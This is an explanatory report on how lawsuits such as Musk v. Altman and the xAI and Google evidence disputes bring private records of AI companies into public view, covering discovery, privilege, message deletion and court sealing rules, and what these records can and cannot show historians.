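# Litigation-Disclosed Documents as Evidence for the History of AI Labs

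## What these documents are and which AI disputes produced them

A litigation-disclosed document is a private record, such as an email, a chat message or a page of notes, that became public through a lawsuit or because one of the parties published it to argue its side. Historians of tobacco, telephone, car and computer companies have worked from such records for decades. Since 2024, these records have also become a main source for the early history of AI companies.

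The best-known AI example is a set of electronic notes that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, kept in his personal files in 2017. In them he considered, among other things, whether OpenAI could turn from a nonprofit into a for-profit company without Elon Musk, its co-founder and one of its largest donors. On January 15, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the notes at length in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's suit against the company. She wrote that they "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk. The next day OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and accused Musk of cherry-picking. Musk's side calls the notes a diary, while OpenAI calls them a journal.

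People fight over these fragments because there is little other evidence. AI companies publish little about how they make decisions, and they write their official histories to persuade. OpenAI describes its web page on the dispute as a collection of facts for readers to examine for themselves, but the next sentence attributes Musk's conduct to jealousy. Public statements can also be accurate but omit important details. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that investors in its new for-profit arm would receive a "capped return." The judge's order puts that cap "north of $250 billion," a figure she took from a company representative's deposition. Someone who read only the announcement could not tell whether the cap would ever limit returns.

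### The legal terms

In a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand relevant records to the other before any trial, in a stage called discovery. Musk's lawyers got Brockman's notes this way. The records a party hands over are called its production, and the public never sees most of them. A party that thinks its opponent has held something back can ask the judge to order the opponent to hand it over. OpenAI (2026) did so that February in a separate Texas suit that X Corp. and xAI, two of Musk's companies, had brought against OpenAI and Apple.

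Custodians are the people whose files the lawyers search, and Brockman was one. If a colleague who was not a custodian wrote more frankly about the same events, the court record would not show it.

Some records are not disclosed even when lawyers find them, because privilege lets a party withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. If an OpenAI executive had asked the company's counsel in 2017 whether a nonprofit could own a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI could have withheld both the question and the answer. In a dispute about corporate structure, privilege leaves a large gap in the record, since people probably set out the options most carefully in legal advice.

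A protective order limits who may see the material the parties exchange. It might, for example, let Musk's outside lawyers read a technical file but not share it with engineers at xAI, the AI company he started in 2023. OpenAI raised this concern early. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk*, reported that the company feared Musk wanted to use discovery to gain access to its technology and asked the court to police his demands carefully.

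Spoliation means destroying or failing to keep evidence that one has a duty to preserve. An executive who knows a lawsuit is coming but leaves a chat app set to erase messages after a week risks spoliation.

Once lawyers have the other side's records, they choose which to use. An exhibit is a document that a party attaches to a court filing or shows at trial. For example, Brockman's notes of November 6, 2017 became Exhibit 43 in Musk's opposition to OpenAI's request to end the case early. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, and the testimony is recorded in a transcript. Musk said in his deposition that he had "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017, and OpenAI's lawyers used the remark to argue that he had waited too long to sue.

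A sealed court filing is secret, and unsealing it makes it public. Often the court seals only parts of a filing. For example, the public copy of the motion that OpenAI (2025) filed that October has its confidential passages redacted.

That motion asked for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without trial because no factual dispute needs a jury. Gonzalez Rogers denied it for the claims against OpenAI. A judge deciding such a motion must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing it, which here was Musk's. Her sentence about deception therefore describes what a jury might reasonably conclude. It is not a finding that Brockman deceived anyone, though it is easy to quote as one.

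Historians use two further terms more than lawyers do. A contemporaneous document is a record made at the time of the events it describes. Brockman's notes on a November 2017 meeting are contemporaneous, unlike Musk's testimony about OpenAI's founding, which he gave more than ten years after the event. A selection effect is the distortion that arises when someone has chosen, for a purpose, which records we see. In March 2024, months before the federal case began, OpenAI published a few emails indicating that Musk had favored dropping the nonprofit form. The emails were real, but a reader who saw only those would have seen only OpenAI's side of the dispute.

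### How private records reach the public

Most of these documents became public as exhibits to court filings. Lawyers attach pages that support specific statements in their briefs, so the legal claims in a case largely determine which documents come out. Musk sued both OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft. For one of his claims to proceed, he had to produce evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was breaking a duty to its donors. As a result, the public can now read a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors were aware of its commercial plans. If Musk had sued only OpenAI, the email would quite possibly still be private.

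Few people read the exhibits themselves, and descriptions of them change as they are repeated. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Brockman assured Musk, through an email to Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that he wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) attributes the same quoted words to an email in which Zilis told Musk what Brockman would like. This is the article's wording after one correction to its description of a 2017 email. The two accounts disagree on whether Brockman wrote the assurance himself or Zilis reported it.

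In early January 2026, thousands of pages from the case were unsealed at once, including depositions taken in 2025 from most of the central figures. Heath (2026) read through them for *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* and noted that the depositions were partial. Lawyers had filed these pages to support motions, so they are not a representative sample of OpenAI's files, and nobody outside the case can tell how they compare with the full productions. In her order of January 15, Gonzalez Rogers granted the parties' joint request to keep other material sealed, partly because much of it had no bearing on the motions before her, and said she would reconsider if anyone used the same documents at trial.

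The judge also decides which exhibits the jury may see. Each side files motions in limine, which are requests before trial to admit or exclude particular evidence. The same court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) dealt with a batch of them in March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the three-week trial included hundreds of pieces of evidence. Thousands of pages had become public in January alone.

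The court streamed live audio of the trial from May 4, 2026, but its notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) prohibited recording or rebroadcasting it. Musk took the stand on April 28, before the stream began, so historians depend on people who were in the room for details such as his tone of voice or a long pause that day.

A party can also publish records itself, as OpenAI did with selected emails in 2024 and longer extracts from Brockman's notes in 2026. The 2026 extracts are useful because they restore sentences that Musk's filing had left out. But no judge rules on what a company puts on its website, and the company decides where each extract starts and stops. OpenAI also interspersed the notes with its own commentary, written more than eight years later.

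Leaks differ from court documents, though readers and writers often mix the two. In a leak, an insider gives a reporter a document or a story, usually anonymously. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi discusses an investigation of OpenAI that relies in part on unnamed sources, including "a person with direct knowledge of the situation." Based on the investigation's account of the falling-out with Musk, thezvi judges Altman's version more accurate. That may be right, but an outsider cannot check it as they could a court exhibit, because the opposing side in a lawsuit usually has a copy of the original and good reason to object to a false quotation. Writers can also have good reasons to mix the two kinds of material. Heath had reported on OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis and says he chose his highlights from the unsealed evidence through that lens, so his list reflects his earlier reporting as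 well as the court file.

### The OpenAI dispute

Lawsuits over copyright, competition and trade secrets have also made documents public, but none has revealed as much about the internal workings of an AI company as *Musk v. Altman*, a federal case in Oakland, California. In this report, "the OpenAI dispute" means that case and the public argument around it.

Musk, who also runs Tesla, co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and the first-named defendant. Brockman, Altman's longtime deputy, was formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, the fourth founder in the court's account, took part in the 2017 talks and appears throughout Brockman's notes. Zilis carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, later sat on OpenAI's board, and joined the suit on Musk's side. Satya Nadella is Microsoft's chief executive. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief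 technology officer after Brockman. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were board members who played key roles in Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. Lawyers deposed Murati, Toner and McCauley. At trial, Steven Molo spoke for Musk and William Savitt for OpenAI.

The main events follow. Those before 2024 come from Gonzalez Rogers's order.

- December 2015: Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever found OpenAI as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Musk gives it about $38 million by 2020, some $12.7 million of that in rent for its offices.
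- Autumn 2017: The founders, worried that donations will not pay for the research, argue about a for-profit structure. Brockman writes the notes.
- February 20, 2018: Musk resigns from the board but keeps paying the rent until September 2020.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Microsoft agrees in July to invest $1 billion.
- February 2024: Musk sues in a California state court, claiming that OpenAI has broken a "Founding Agreement." OpenAI replies in March that no such agreement exists and publishes its selection of emails.
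- August 5, 2024: Musk (2024) files a new, 83-page complaint in federal court.
- November 2024: Musk amends the complaint on November 14, adding Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs, as the federal court (2025) later recorded. Private emails among the founders become public through the case in the same month.
- March 4, 2025: Gonzalez Rogers declines to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case runs, but offers an early trial, Fortune (2025) reported.
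- January 2026: Thousands of pages of evidence come open, the judge sends the case to a jury, and OpenAI publishes its extracts from the notes.
- April 24–25, 2026: Musk drops his fraud claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, which leaves claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.
- April 28, 2026: The lawyers give their opening statements and Musk testifies first. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) has Molo telling jurors that the defendants "stole a charity" and Savitt telling them that Musk sued because he did not get his way.
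- May 14, 2026: The lawyers make their closing arguments. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* has OpenAI's counsel urging jurors to ask themselves who was telling the truth.
- May 18, 2026: The jury, acting in an advisory role, finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge accepts the finding, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

The withdrawal of the fraud claims matters for anyone who reads the notes as a confession. Fraud depended on whether Brockman and Altman meant what they told Musk, and Gonzalez Rogers weighed the notes as evidence of intent when ruling on that claim. After the withdrawal, the jurors did not need to decide the question. They did not reach the merits of the remaining claims either. The Decoder (2026) reported that they answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit. No court has therefore ruled on what the notes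 reveal.

The difficulty with these documents is interpreting them, not establishing that they are genuine. Gonzalez Rogers remarked in a footnote that the parties might disagree about the "import or framing" of the facts in the exhibits, but not about their existence. OpenAI accepts that Brockman wrote the words but disputes what he meant. It is hard to know how much a private record can show about what the people building AI intended when its author wrote it for his own purposes, lawyers picked it from a much larger pile, and each side released it to win.

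## What gets written down and what is deleted

Brockman's notes reached a judge because he typed out his thoughts in 2017 and still had the files when Musk's lawyers asked for them. Most of what executives say to one another is never recorded, and much of what they type now goes through apps that delete it on a timer. Lawyers therefore choose their exhibits from an incomplete record, and the people whose conduct is in dispute decided much of what it contains.

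### How a matter gets into the file

Some disagreements are never written down because founders who share an office can settle them in person. The 2017 argument at OpenAI probably left so many emails because Musk was dealing with the others at a distance, often through Zilis.

People who do write may expect a stranger to read the result someday. Companies that have had legal trouble train their staff to avoid talk of crushing competitors, to phone instead of writing, and to copy a lawyer on emails. General Motors' lawyers held up the memoir of its former chairman, Alfred Sloan, for years because they feared that antitrust prosecutors would use it. The same expectation can also produce extra documents. A manager who sees a lawsuit coming may send a colleague a careful email about how properly she has behaved, and decades later it will look like any other document from the time. OpenAI's founders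 ran a small nonprofit in 2017 and had little reason to write for a courtroom. People at AI companies now know that a federal judge has quoted Brockman's private notes at length, so files from the late 2020s are likely to be more guarded than those from the 2010s.

A company's retention policy sets how long it keeps each kind of record before deleting it. Emails might be kept for years and chats for a day. US law allows such policies. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court observed that they are common in business and that companies adopt them partly to keep information from others, including the government. A manager does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances.

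Whose account employees use also matters, because a company has to search only what it controls. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, asked for OpenAI employees' direct messages on X. OpenAI answered that it had no control over them and that California law barred it from asking its staff for access. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted the request in part anyway, SDNY Blog reported. Had she accepted OpenAI's argument, employees could have kept a work conversation out of the production by moving it to a personal account.

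### The duty to preserve, and Rule 37(e)

A company may follow its deletion schedule until it can foresee a lawsuit. From then on it must keep whatever may be relevant, and its lawyers normally send staff a legal hold, a notice telling them to stop deleting. The duty can begin well before anyone files a complaint, and it usually begins earlier for plaintiffs, since they know they plan to sue.

If electronic records disappear anyway, a federal judge turns to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Three conditions have to hold before she can do anything under it:

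1. The party should have kept the information because it was in a lawsuit or anticipated one.
2. The information disappeared because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery. If the person who received a vanished message kept a copy, this condition fails.

The judge's options then depend on harm and intent. If the loss damaged the other side's case ("prejudice," in the rule's language), she may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the damage. The heavier penalties require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information in the lawsuit, and even gross negligence is not enough. If she finds such intent, she may presume that the lost material was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case outright. A federal judge in California imposed the last of these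 penalties in 2020, in a suit by the self-driving car company WeRide. The defendant's chief executive had introduced a disappearing-message app and told staff that they had better use it.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state court that hears many fights over corporate control, can presume facts against a party that was merely reckless in failing to preserve evidence, which a federal judge cannot do under Rule 37(e). *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages* (Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and colleagues) describes how the court applied that standard in late May 2026 to a suit over the merger of the wrestling company WWE. Vince McMahon, WWE's co-founder, and other leaders had let messages delete themselves on Signal, an encrypted app with a disappearing-message setting. According to Bloomberg Law's *McMahon, WWE Leaders Sanctioned for Deleting Signal Messages* (2026),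 the judge found that they "acted recklessly" and will presume some facts against them.

A court's refusal to punish a party is poor evidence that nothing went missing. The judge may have found a loss but no intent, or found that other documents replaced what was lost. A presumption against a party doesn't show what the missing messages contained, because it only puts the risk of error on whoever caused the gap.

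### OpenAI's accusation against xAI

The most detailed AI example comes from the Texas suit in which X Corp. and xAI allege that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone unfairly shuts out rivals such as Grok, xAI's chatbot. On February 2, 2026, OpenAI asked the court to act against what it called xAI's "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence. OpenAI said the plaintiffs had so far handed over a few corporate policies but no internal emails, texts or chats.

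OpenAI's main evidence is a sworn declaration by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He says that disappearing messages were the default at the company, and that John Hering, an xAI investor and friend of Musk's, told him as soon as he was hired to use them. He discussed business with Musk only over Signal and XChat, the messaging service of Musk's platform X, and Musk set those messages to disappear within a week. The messages covered subjects including xAI's strategy and finances and how Grok compared with ChatGPT. He says that messages with more sensitive information were set to disappear sooner. He does not recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents, although xAI was already suing OpenAI in California. He now works for OpenAI, which its lawyers disclosed in a footnote.

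That last fact should lower a reader's confidence, but not to zero. He was there, he swore to specific settings on specific apps, and other xAI employees could contradict him if he made them up. He saw the timers, and he inferred from his dealings with Musk that Musk wanted to make sure nobody preserved the messages. OpenAI's lawyers go further and argue that xAI's staff matched the timers to the "litigation sensitivity" of each message. In the passages that OpenAI quotes, he does not explain what made information sensitive, and a finance chief's most sensitive material could just as well be a funding round that he does not want to leak.

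The date on which xAI's duty began is also disputable. OpenAI puts it at June 10, 2024, when Apple announced the ChatGPT deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. But Musk was threatening a ban, not a lawsuit. OpenAI has a stronger argument for November 2024, when xAI joined the California case as a plaintiff, and for the months just before the Texas suit was filed in August 2025, when the plaintiffs must have been preparing it.

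xAI's known answer is thin. OpenAI had asked it to admit that its executives and employees, Musk included, had used such apps for relevant messages since June 2024. The plaintiffs first refused to respond, calling the question irrelevant. On December 31, 2025 they replied that they were not currently aware of any such messages and denied the request on that basis. This is OpenAI's description of a confidential document, but if it is accurate the denial is worth little, because nobody can be aware of a message that no longer exists. X has made its own complaints about OpenAI's conduct, which Varona (2026) reported in *OpenAI 'Persistently Evaded' Antitrust Suit Discovery, X Says*. When the two sides later fought over Musk's email, X told the court that Musk was not himself a plaintiff and that no one was refusing to cooperate, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk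 messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). Neither argument answers the finance chief.

The rulings that followed in the spring concerned the production of records and left the destruction charge undecided. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) of May 13, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray ruled on a separate OpenAI motion from April, telling the plaintiffs to search Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts, and to finish producing his XChat and text messages by June 3. Judge Mark Pittman upheld the order in early June. Law360's list of its stories on the case, *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, shows no ruling on the February motion up to mid-May, but it also omits the motion itself. In September, X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) resolved their claims against Apple while the case against OpenAI went on, as Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple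 Antitrust Claims*. A historian should therefore cite the destruction charge as OpenAI's allegation.

Two details from the spring complicate this account. At the May hearing the plaintiffs' lawyers said that they were still working through XChat and text messages, so they had not conceded that everything was gone. On May 29, however, OpenAI counted only ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges, and nothing from Signal or XChat, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). An outsider cannot tell from those numbers whether the messages had vanished or the lawyers were slow. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quotes Pittman's reasons, one of which was that xAI's finance chief had sent financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address. If this was the same man who swore that he discussed business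 with Musk only over Signal and XChat, his "only" was too strong, but there is no conflict if it was a successor. Either way, some of the history that seems to have vanished may be on another company's mail server.

Musk's companies had faced the problem before. In October 2022, while Twitter was suing to make Musk complete his purchase of the company, the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that his custodians had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves and that the messages were "irretrievably lost." The court put off deciding on a remedy, and the case ended when Musk bought Twitter that month. This is stronger evidence of habit than the declaration, because a judge reached the conclusion and the witness's present employer had no part in it.

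The main case in this history, *Musk v. Altman*, raises a similar doubt. In September 2025 the court criticized Musk's lawyers for a lack of transparency about the documents they were producing and wrote that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with Musk's text messages. The quotation comes from OpenAI's brief, which shortens it in two places. Unless a later production filled the gap, the exhibits contain many of Brockman's private thoughts but may be missing many of Musk's text messages.

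### What three judges did about Google's chats

Google's case is older and better documented, and three federal judges examined largely the same conduct. In 2008 Google told employees that it faced significant legal and regulatory matters, asked them to think before they wrote, and made its internal chats "off the record" by default. One-to-one chats were then deleted after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. When it was sued, Google did not turn history on for employees under a legal hold. Until it changed the policy in early 2023, it left each of them to decide whether a conversation was relevant and change the setting themselves.

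A training program called "Communicate with Care" warned employees against using words that antitrust lawyers look for, such as "market share" and "dominance." It also encouraged them to add a lawyer to sensitive emails, mark the emails privileged and ask for advice. The Justice Department argued that the request for advice was often a pretense and that the lawyer frequently never replied. Even when a judge rejects the privilege claim, the other side may have spent months fighting to obtain the email.

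In October 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked in a group chat whether it could be switched to "history off," and then apparently tried to delete the request. In other surviving chats, employees remind each other that history is on when sensitive subjects come up. These messages are good evidence that people sorted conversations by subject, since a blanket 24-hour deletion rule would not have produced them.

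Judge James Donato was the first to hear the evidence, in the case that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, and others brought over Google's app store. In March 2023 he found that Google had intended to subvert discovery and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs on the issue. At the trial that December, he told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. He called the conduct "deeply troubling," a remark that 9to5Mac recalled when it covered the xAI accusation. The jury found against Google, but it is not publicly known how much the missing chats influenced the verdict.

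Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the government's search case in August 2024, was just as critical but imposed no sanctions. He wrote that he was "taken aback" by the lengths to which Google went to avoid a paper trail. He thought Google had learned from the antitrust case against Microsoft, in which blunt internal emails did great damage, and had trained its staff quite effectively not to create bad evidence. But he had already found Google liable on other grounds, so sanctions would not have changed the result. He warned that the company might not be so lucky next time. In April 2025, in the advertising technology case, Judge Leonie Brinkema also thought that Google's disregard for the rules on evidence and its misuse of privilege might well deserve sanctions. She did not decide whether to impose them, because the surviving documents were enough to find against the company.

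The outcome depended heavily on whether a jury or a judge decided the facts. Donato had a jury that needed to be told what to make of the missing chats, while Mehta and Brinkema were deciding the facts themselves and could do without them. A historian who looked only at penalties would conclude that Google behaved worse in the Epic case than in the other two, but its conduct was largely the same in all three.

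### The deleted book datasets

OpenAI also faces a dispute over deletion, in the copyright suits that authors and newspapers have brought in New York. The 2020 paper that introduced its GPT-3 model listed two book collections, Books1 and Books2, in the training data and gave almost no information about where they came from. The authors suing OpenAI believe the books came from Library Genesis, a pirate library. OpenAI deleted both collections in 2022, roughly a year before the first of these authors sued, and later said it did so because it had stopped using them.

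The authors asked for the internal messages about the deletion, including a Slack channel with "excise-libgen" in its name, and OpenAI claimed privilege. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful copyright infringement, compared with an ordinary maximum of $30,000, so damages could depend heavily on what OpenAI's staff believed about the books. In November 2025 Wang, the magistrate judge who had ruled on the X messages, ordered OpenAI to hand over much of the material and to let the authors' lawyers question its in-house counsel. She reasoned that OpenAI could not give disuse as its reason for the deletion and then keep that reason secret, and that it had made its own good faith an issue in the case. OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal, so her order may not be the final ruling on whether the messages are privileged.

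The timing helps OpenAI because no author had yet sued in 2022, though whether it should have foreseen a suit is a separate question. The episode is useful to historians because several people had to discuss the deletion to carry it out, and their discussion survived. The data are gone, so nobody can now list the books in the folders. When chats erase themselves on a timer, nobody has to discuss the deletion, so no similar record is left.

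### How much silence in the file is worth

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders discussed a particular danger, then finds no document about it. If the company keeps nearly everything, perhaps 80% of such discussions would leave a findable record, so finding none should lower the estimate to about one in six. If the leaders set their messages to delete after a week, perhaps 5% would leave a record, and finding none lowers the estimate only to about 49%. These percentages are invented, but they show why historians need to know how a company kept its records before drawing conclusions from a missing document. For that purpose, a brief about xAI's message settings may be more useful than a dozen of its emails.

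Timers also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI's record today shows its founders worrying, scheming and changing their minds, while xAI's contains ten emails from Musk. The difference might come from a message-deletion setting on a phone, rather than from OpenAI having a more troubled conscience or worse intentions. Disclosure also makes later records less candid, because each time a candid note embarrasses its author, other executives learn to stop writing them. Some tobacco companies went further and destroyed files.

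Companies have ordinary reasons to delete messages. Old messages are a liability in a data breach, and they contain details of employees' private lives. Storage is cheap, but having lawyers review millions of chats is expensive. AI companies in particular have secrets that rivals would like to read. Historians should therefore be slow to treat an auto-delete timer as evidence of guilt, though the messages are lost whatever the reason for deleting them.

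The reason for deleting messages affects which ones are missing. If a company erases every chat after 90 days whatever its subject, the losses have little to do with content, and the chats that survive by accident are a rough sample. If people set the timer for each conversation, the sensitive ones go first. It therefore matters whether one period applied to everything, whether deletion stopped when a lawsuit became foreseeable, and whether surviving messages show anyone changing the setting partway through. Google kept deleting chats after a lawsuit was foreseeable, and surviving messages show people changing the setting. According to the finance chief, xAI did not apply one period to everything and also kept deleting after a lawsuit was foreseeable, but that account is still untested. Even a uniform schedule can skew the record, because employees who know that chats are deleted and emails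 are kept will move awkward conversations to chat.

A missing record matters when one ought to exist. If a board normally minutes its votes but has no minute of a particular one, the gap needs explaining. The same is true if a company sent legal holds in every earlier lawsuit but none in this one. A historian usually learns very little from the absence of chat messages.

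## How a private file becomes a public exhibit

Suppose a research manager at an AI lab writes to her boss in March 2021: "Legal will hate this, but if we wait for the safety team's evals we lose the launch window. I say we ship." Evals are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. An hour later the boss replies that the board decided yesterday to hold the launch until the evals are finished. Four years later, investors sue the lab in the Northern District of California, claiming it lied to them about its safety testing. Both messages have survived, but whether the public ever reads them depends on a series of decisions, most of which lawyers make in private.

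### From the mailbox to the other side's lawyers

The lawyers first settle whose files to search. Under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on factors such as the money at stake, each side's resources, and whether the burden of a search outweighs its likely benefit. The lab wants few custodians, the people whose files are searched, because each one adds expense and may have written something damaging. The investors want many, especially people who wrote frankly or left angry. The manager's email is in two mailboxes, so a search is more likely to find it than a note someone writes only to himself, as Brockman did.

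If the two sides cannot agree, a magistrate judge usually decides. In the Texas suit over ChatGPT and the iPhone, X and xAI asked the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas to make Jan Leike a custodian in January 2026. Leike had led OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control, until he resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticized the company's priorities. It is unclear what he would have known about a contract with Apple, but a critic's emails are attractive to an opponent. Judge Ray did not rule immediately and gave OpenAI until January 29 to object in writing.

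The two sides agree on search terms, and people read only the messages in a custodian's mailbox that match them. If the investors ask for "evaluat*", with the asterisk standing for any ending, the search will miss "evals." They may not know the lab's slang, and the lab's lawyers have little reason to teach them. In larger cases, lawyers also use software that ranks messages by their resemblance to ones already marked relevant. X, xAI and OpenAI settled nearly all their differences over search terms before Ray heard them. Parties normally settle these disputes themselves, so outsiders often never learn which terms shaped the record.

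Next, the lab's own lawyers, many of them junior or temporary, read the matching messages and pick out those that answer the investors' written requests. They tend to read the requests narrowly, but a lawyer who withholds a plainly relevant email risks sanctions. Some companies instead hand over so many harmless emails that the damaging ones are hard to find. The investors cannot see what the reviewers leave out, so they can fight only for documents they already know about. Musk's lawyers knew about a memo on Brockman that OpenAI's board had reviewed before dismissing Altman in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers upheld a magistrate judge's order that Sutskever hand it over, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

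Technical material can also stay out of the file because a judge finds it irrelevant. xAI wanted OpenAI's source code, arguing that it would help show that Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone. Ray refused because he thought the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He said that, in any case, a party must first try to get what it needs from less sensitive material. The ruling seems sensible, but a historian working from that case will learn far more about what executives wrote to one another than about how their systems worked.

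The reviewers also pull out privileged messages. The words "Legal will hate this" do not make the manager's email privileged, because she was not asking a lawyer for advice. If she had copied the lab's counsel and added a question, the lab would probably have withheld the email, at least at first. The lab must list what it withholds in a privilege log, typically with the date, the sender, the recipients and a vague description. These logs are worth looking for when a party files one, because a historian who finds forty messages to counsel in one week can infer that the lab's leaders were worried then, though not exactly what about.

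The lab then hands over the rest. It prints a serial number, known as a Bates number, on each page, and often a confidentiality label. The parties usually write the protective order themselves and ask the judge to sign it. The *Stipulated Protective Order* (2023) in litigation against Uber in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has one label for confidential pages and a stricter one for pages that only attorneys may see. The company producing the page picks the label. Companies label freely because labeling takes little effort and an accidental disclosure is hard to undo. In the Uber order, the parties acknowledged that their agreement gave no blanket protection and no right to file anything under seal. In practice, the public cannot see the email until someone files it. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge stop a newspaper that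 was being sued from printing what it had learned only through discovery in the case.

Historians can use the serial numbers to estimate roughly how much they are missing. OpenAI's press release about Altman's dismissal, which the defense marked as an exhibit for the 2026 trial, has numbers ending in 39061 and 39062. If OpenAI's lawyers counted from one without gaps, the company had produced at least 39,000 pages. A financial model in the authors' copyright suit against Anthropic has a number ending in 0279410, which on the same assumption means at least 279,000 pages.

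The investors' lawyer now has the file. She may need fifty documents out of a quarter of a million pages, and she has no reason to look for a fair sample. She has to prove that the lab knowingly made a false statement, so she will use the manager's email and leave the lab to bring up the boss's reply, which weakens her case. She may first question the manager about the email in a deposition, then attach it to a brief. Brockman's notes were narrowed in the same way. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that the material ran to hundreds of pages. Musk's brief quoted a few lines. One November 2017 entry, probably the one attached to that brief as Exhibit 43, became Exhibit 161 at trial, so anyone citing an exhibit number should say which set it belongs to.

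### Who may read what the lawyers file

The lab has labeled the email confidential, so the investors' lawyer cannot file it directly on the public docket. Under the Northern District of California's Civil Local Rule 79-5, she files it provisionally under seal and identifies the lab as the party that wants it kept secret. The lab then has seven days to file a statement explaining, for each passage, its legitimate interest in secrecy, the injury that publication would cause, and why a smaller redaction would not be enough. If it files nothing, the judge may unseal the email without further notice.

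The justification needed to seal the email depends on the filing it is attached to. American courts recognize a general right to inspect court records, which the Supreme Court described in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978) while refusing broadcasters copies of White House tapes from the Watergate trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, built a two-level test on this right. In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), it held that anyone who wants to seal papers attached to a motion that could decide the case needs "compelling reasons" supported by specific facts. Neither embarrassment nor an existing protective order is enough. For papers on side issues, such as a dispute over search terms, a party needs only "good cause," the same modest standard judges apply when they sign protective orders.

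The test left unclear which standard applied to important motions that don't formally end a case. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), car owners asked for a preliminary injunction, an order made before trial, over an alleged defect in their vehicles' power systems. The trial judge applied the lower standard to the sealed papers because the motion could not end the case. The Ninth Circuit held instead that the higher standard applies whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related to the merits." The brief to which the manager's email was attached easily meets that description, because it concerns whether the lab lied.

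Companies that want documents sealed rely on a qualification from the *Nixon* case. When Meta (2025) asked to seal papers in a copyright suit over its AI models, it reminded the judge that the presumption of access "is not absolute." Less than a week earlier, Judge Vince Chhabria had written that a previous Meta request looked designed to avoid bad publicity. That is probably a common motive, but a company cannot give it as a reason, so it has to describe the embarrassing passage as commercially sensitive.

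Some judges check such descriptions closely. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), issued in the authors' suit against Anthropic, goes through the requests passage by passage, after what the judge called an "epidemic of oversealing" on both sides. Anthropic wanted to hide much of a strategy memo. The judge made several passages public because the memo was more than two years old, dated from a time when the data team had four people, and recorded what staff were thinking at the time of the disputed conduct. The judge also made public an employee's remark that books were better than web content. Most of the exact quantities and prices stayed secret, though in several places the judge hid only the numeral and left the unit, such as "million," visible. For Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, the judge disclosed the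 percentages that made up the training data but hid the name of every source except books and academic writing.

Sealing therefore removes numbers more than opinions. This makes legal sense, because a competitor could use a price list and could do little with a two-year-old remark. But it leaves historians with many remarks and few figures to check them against.

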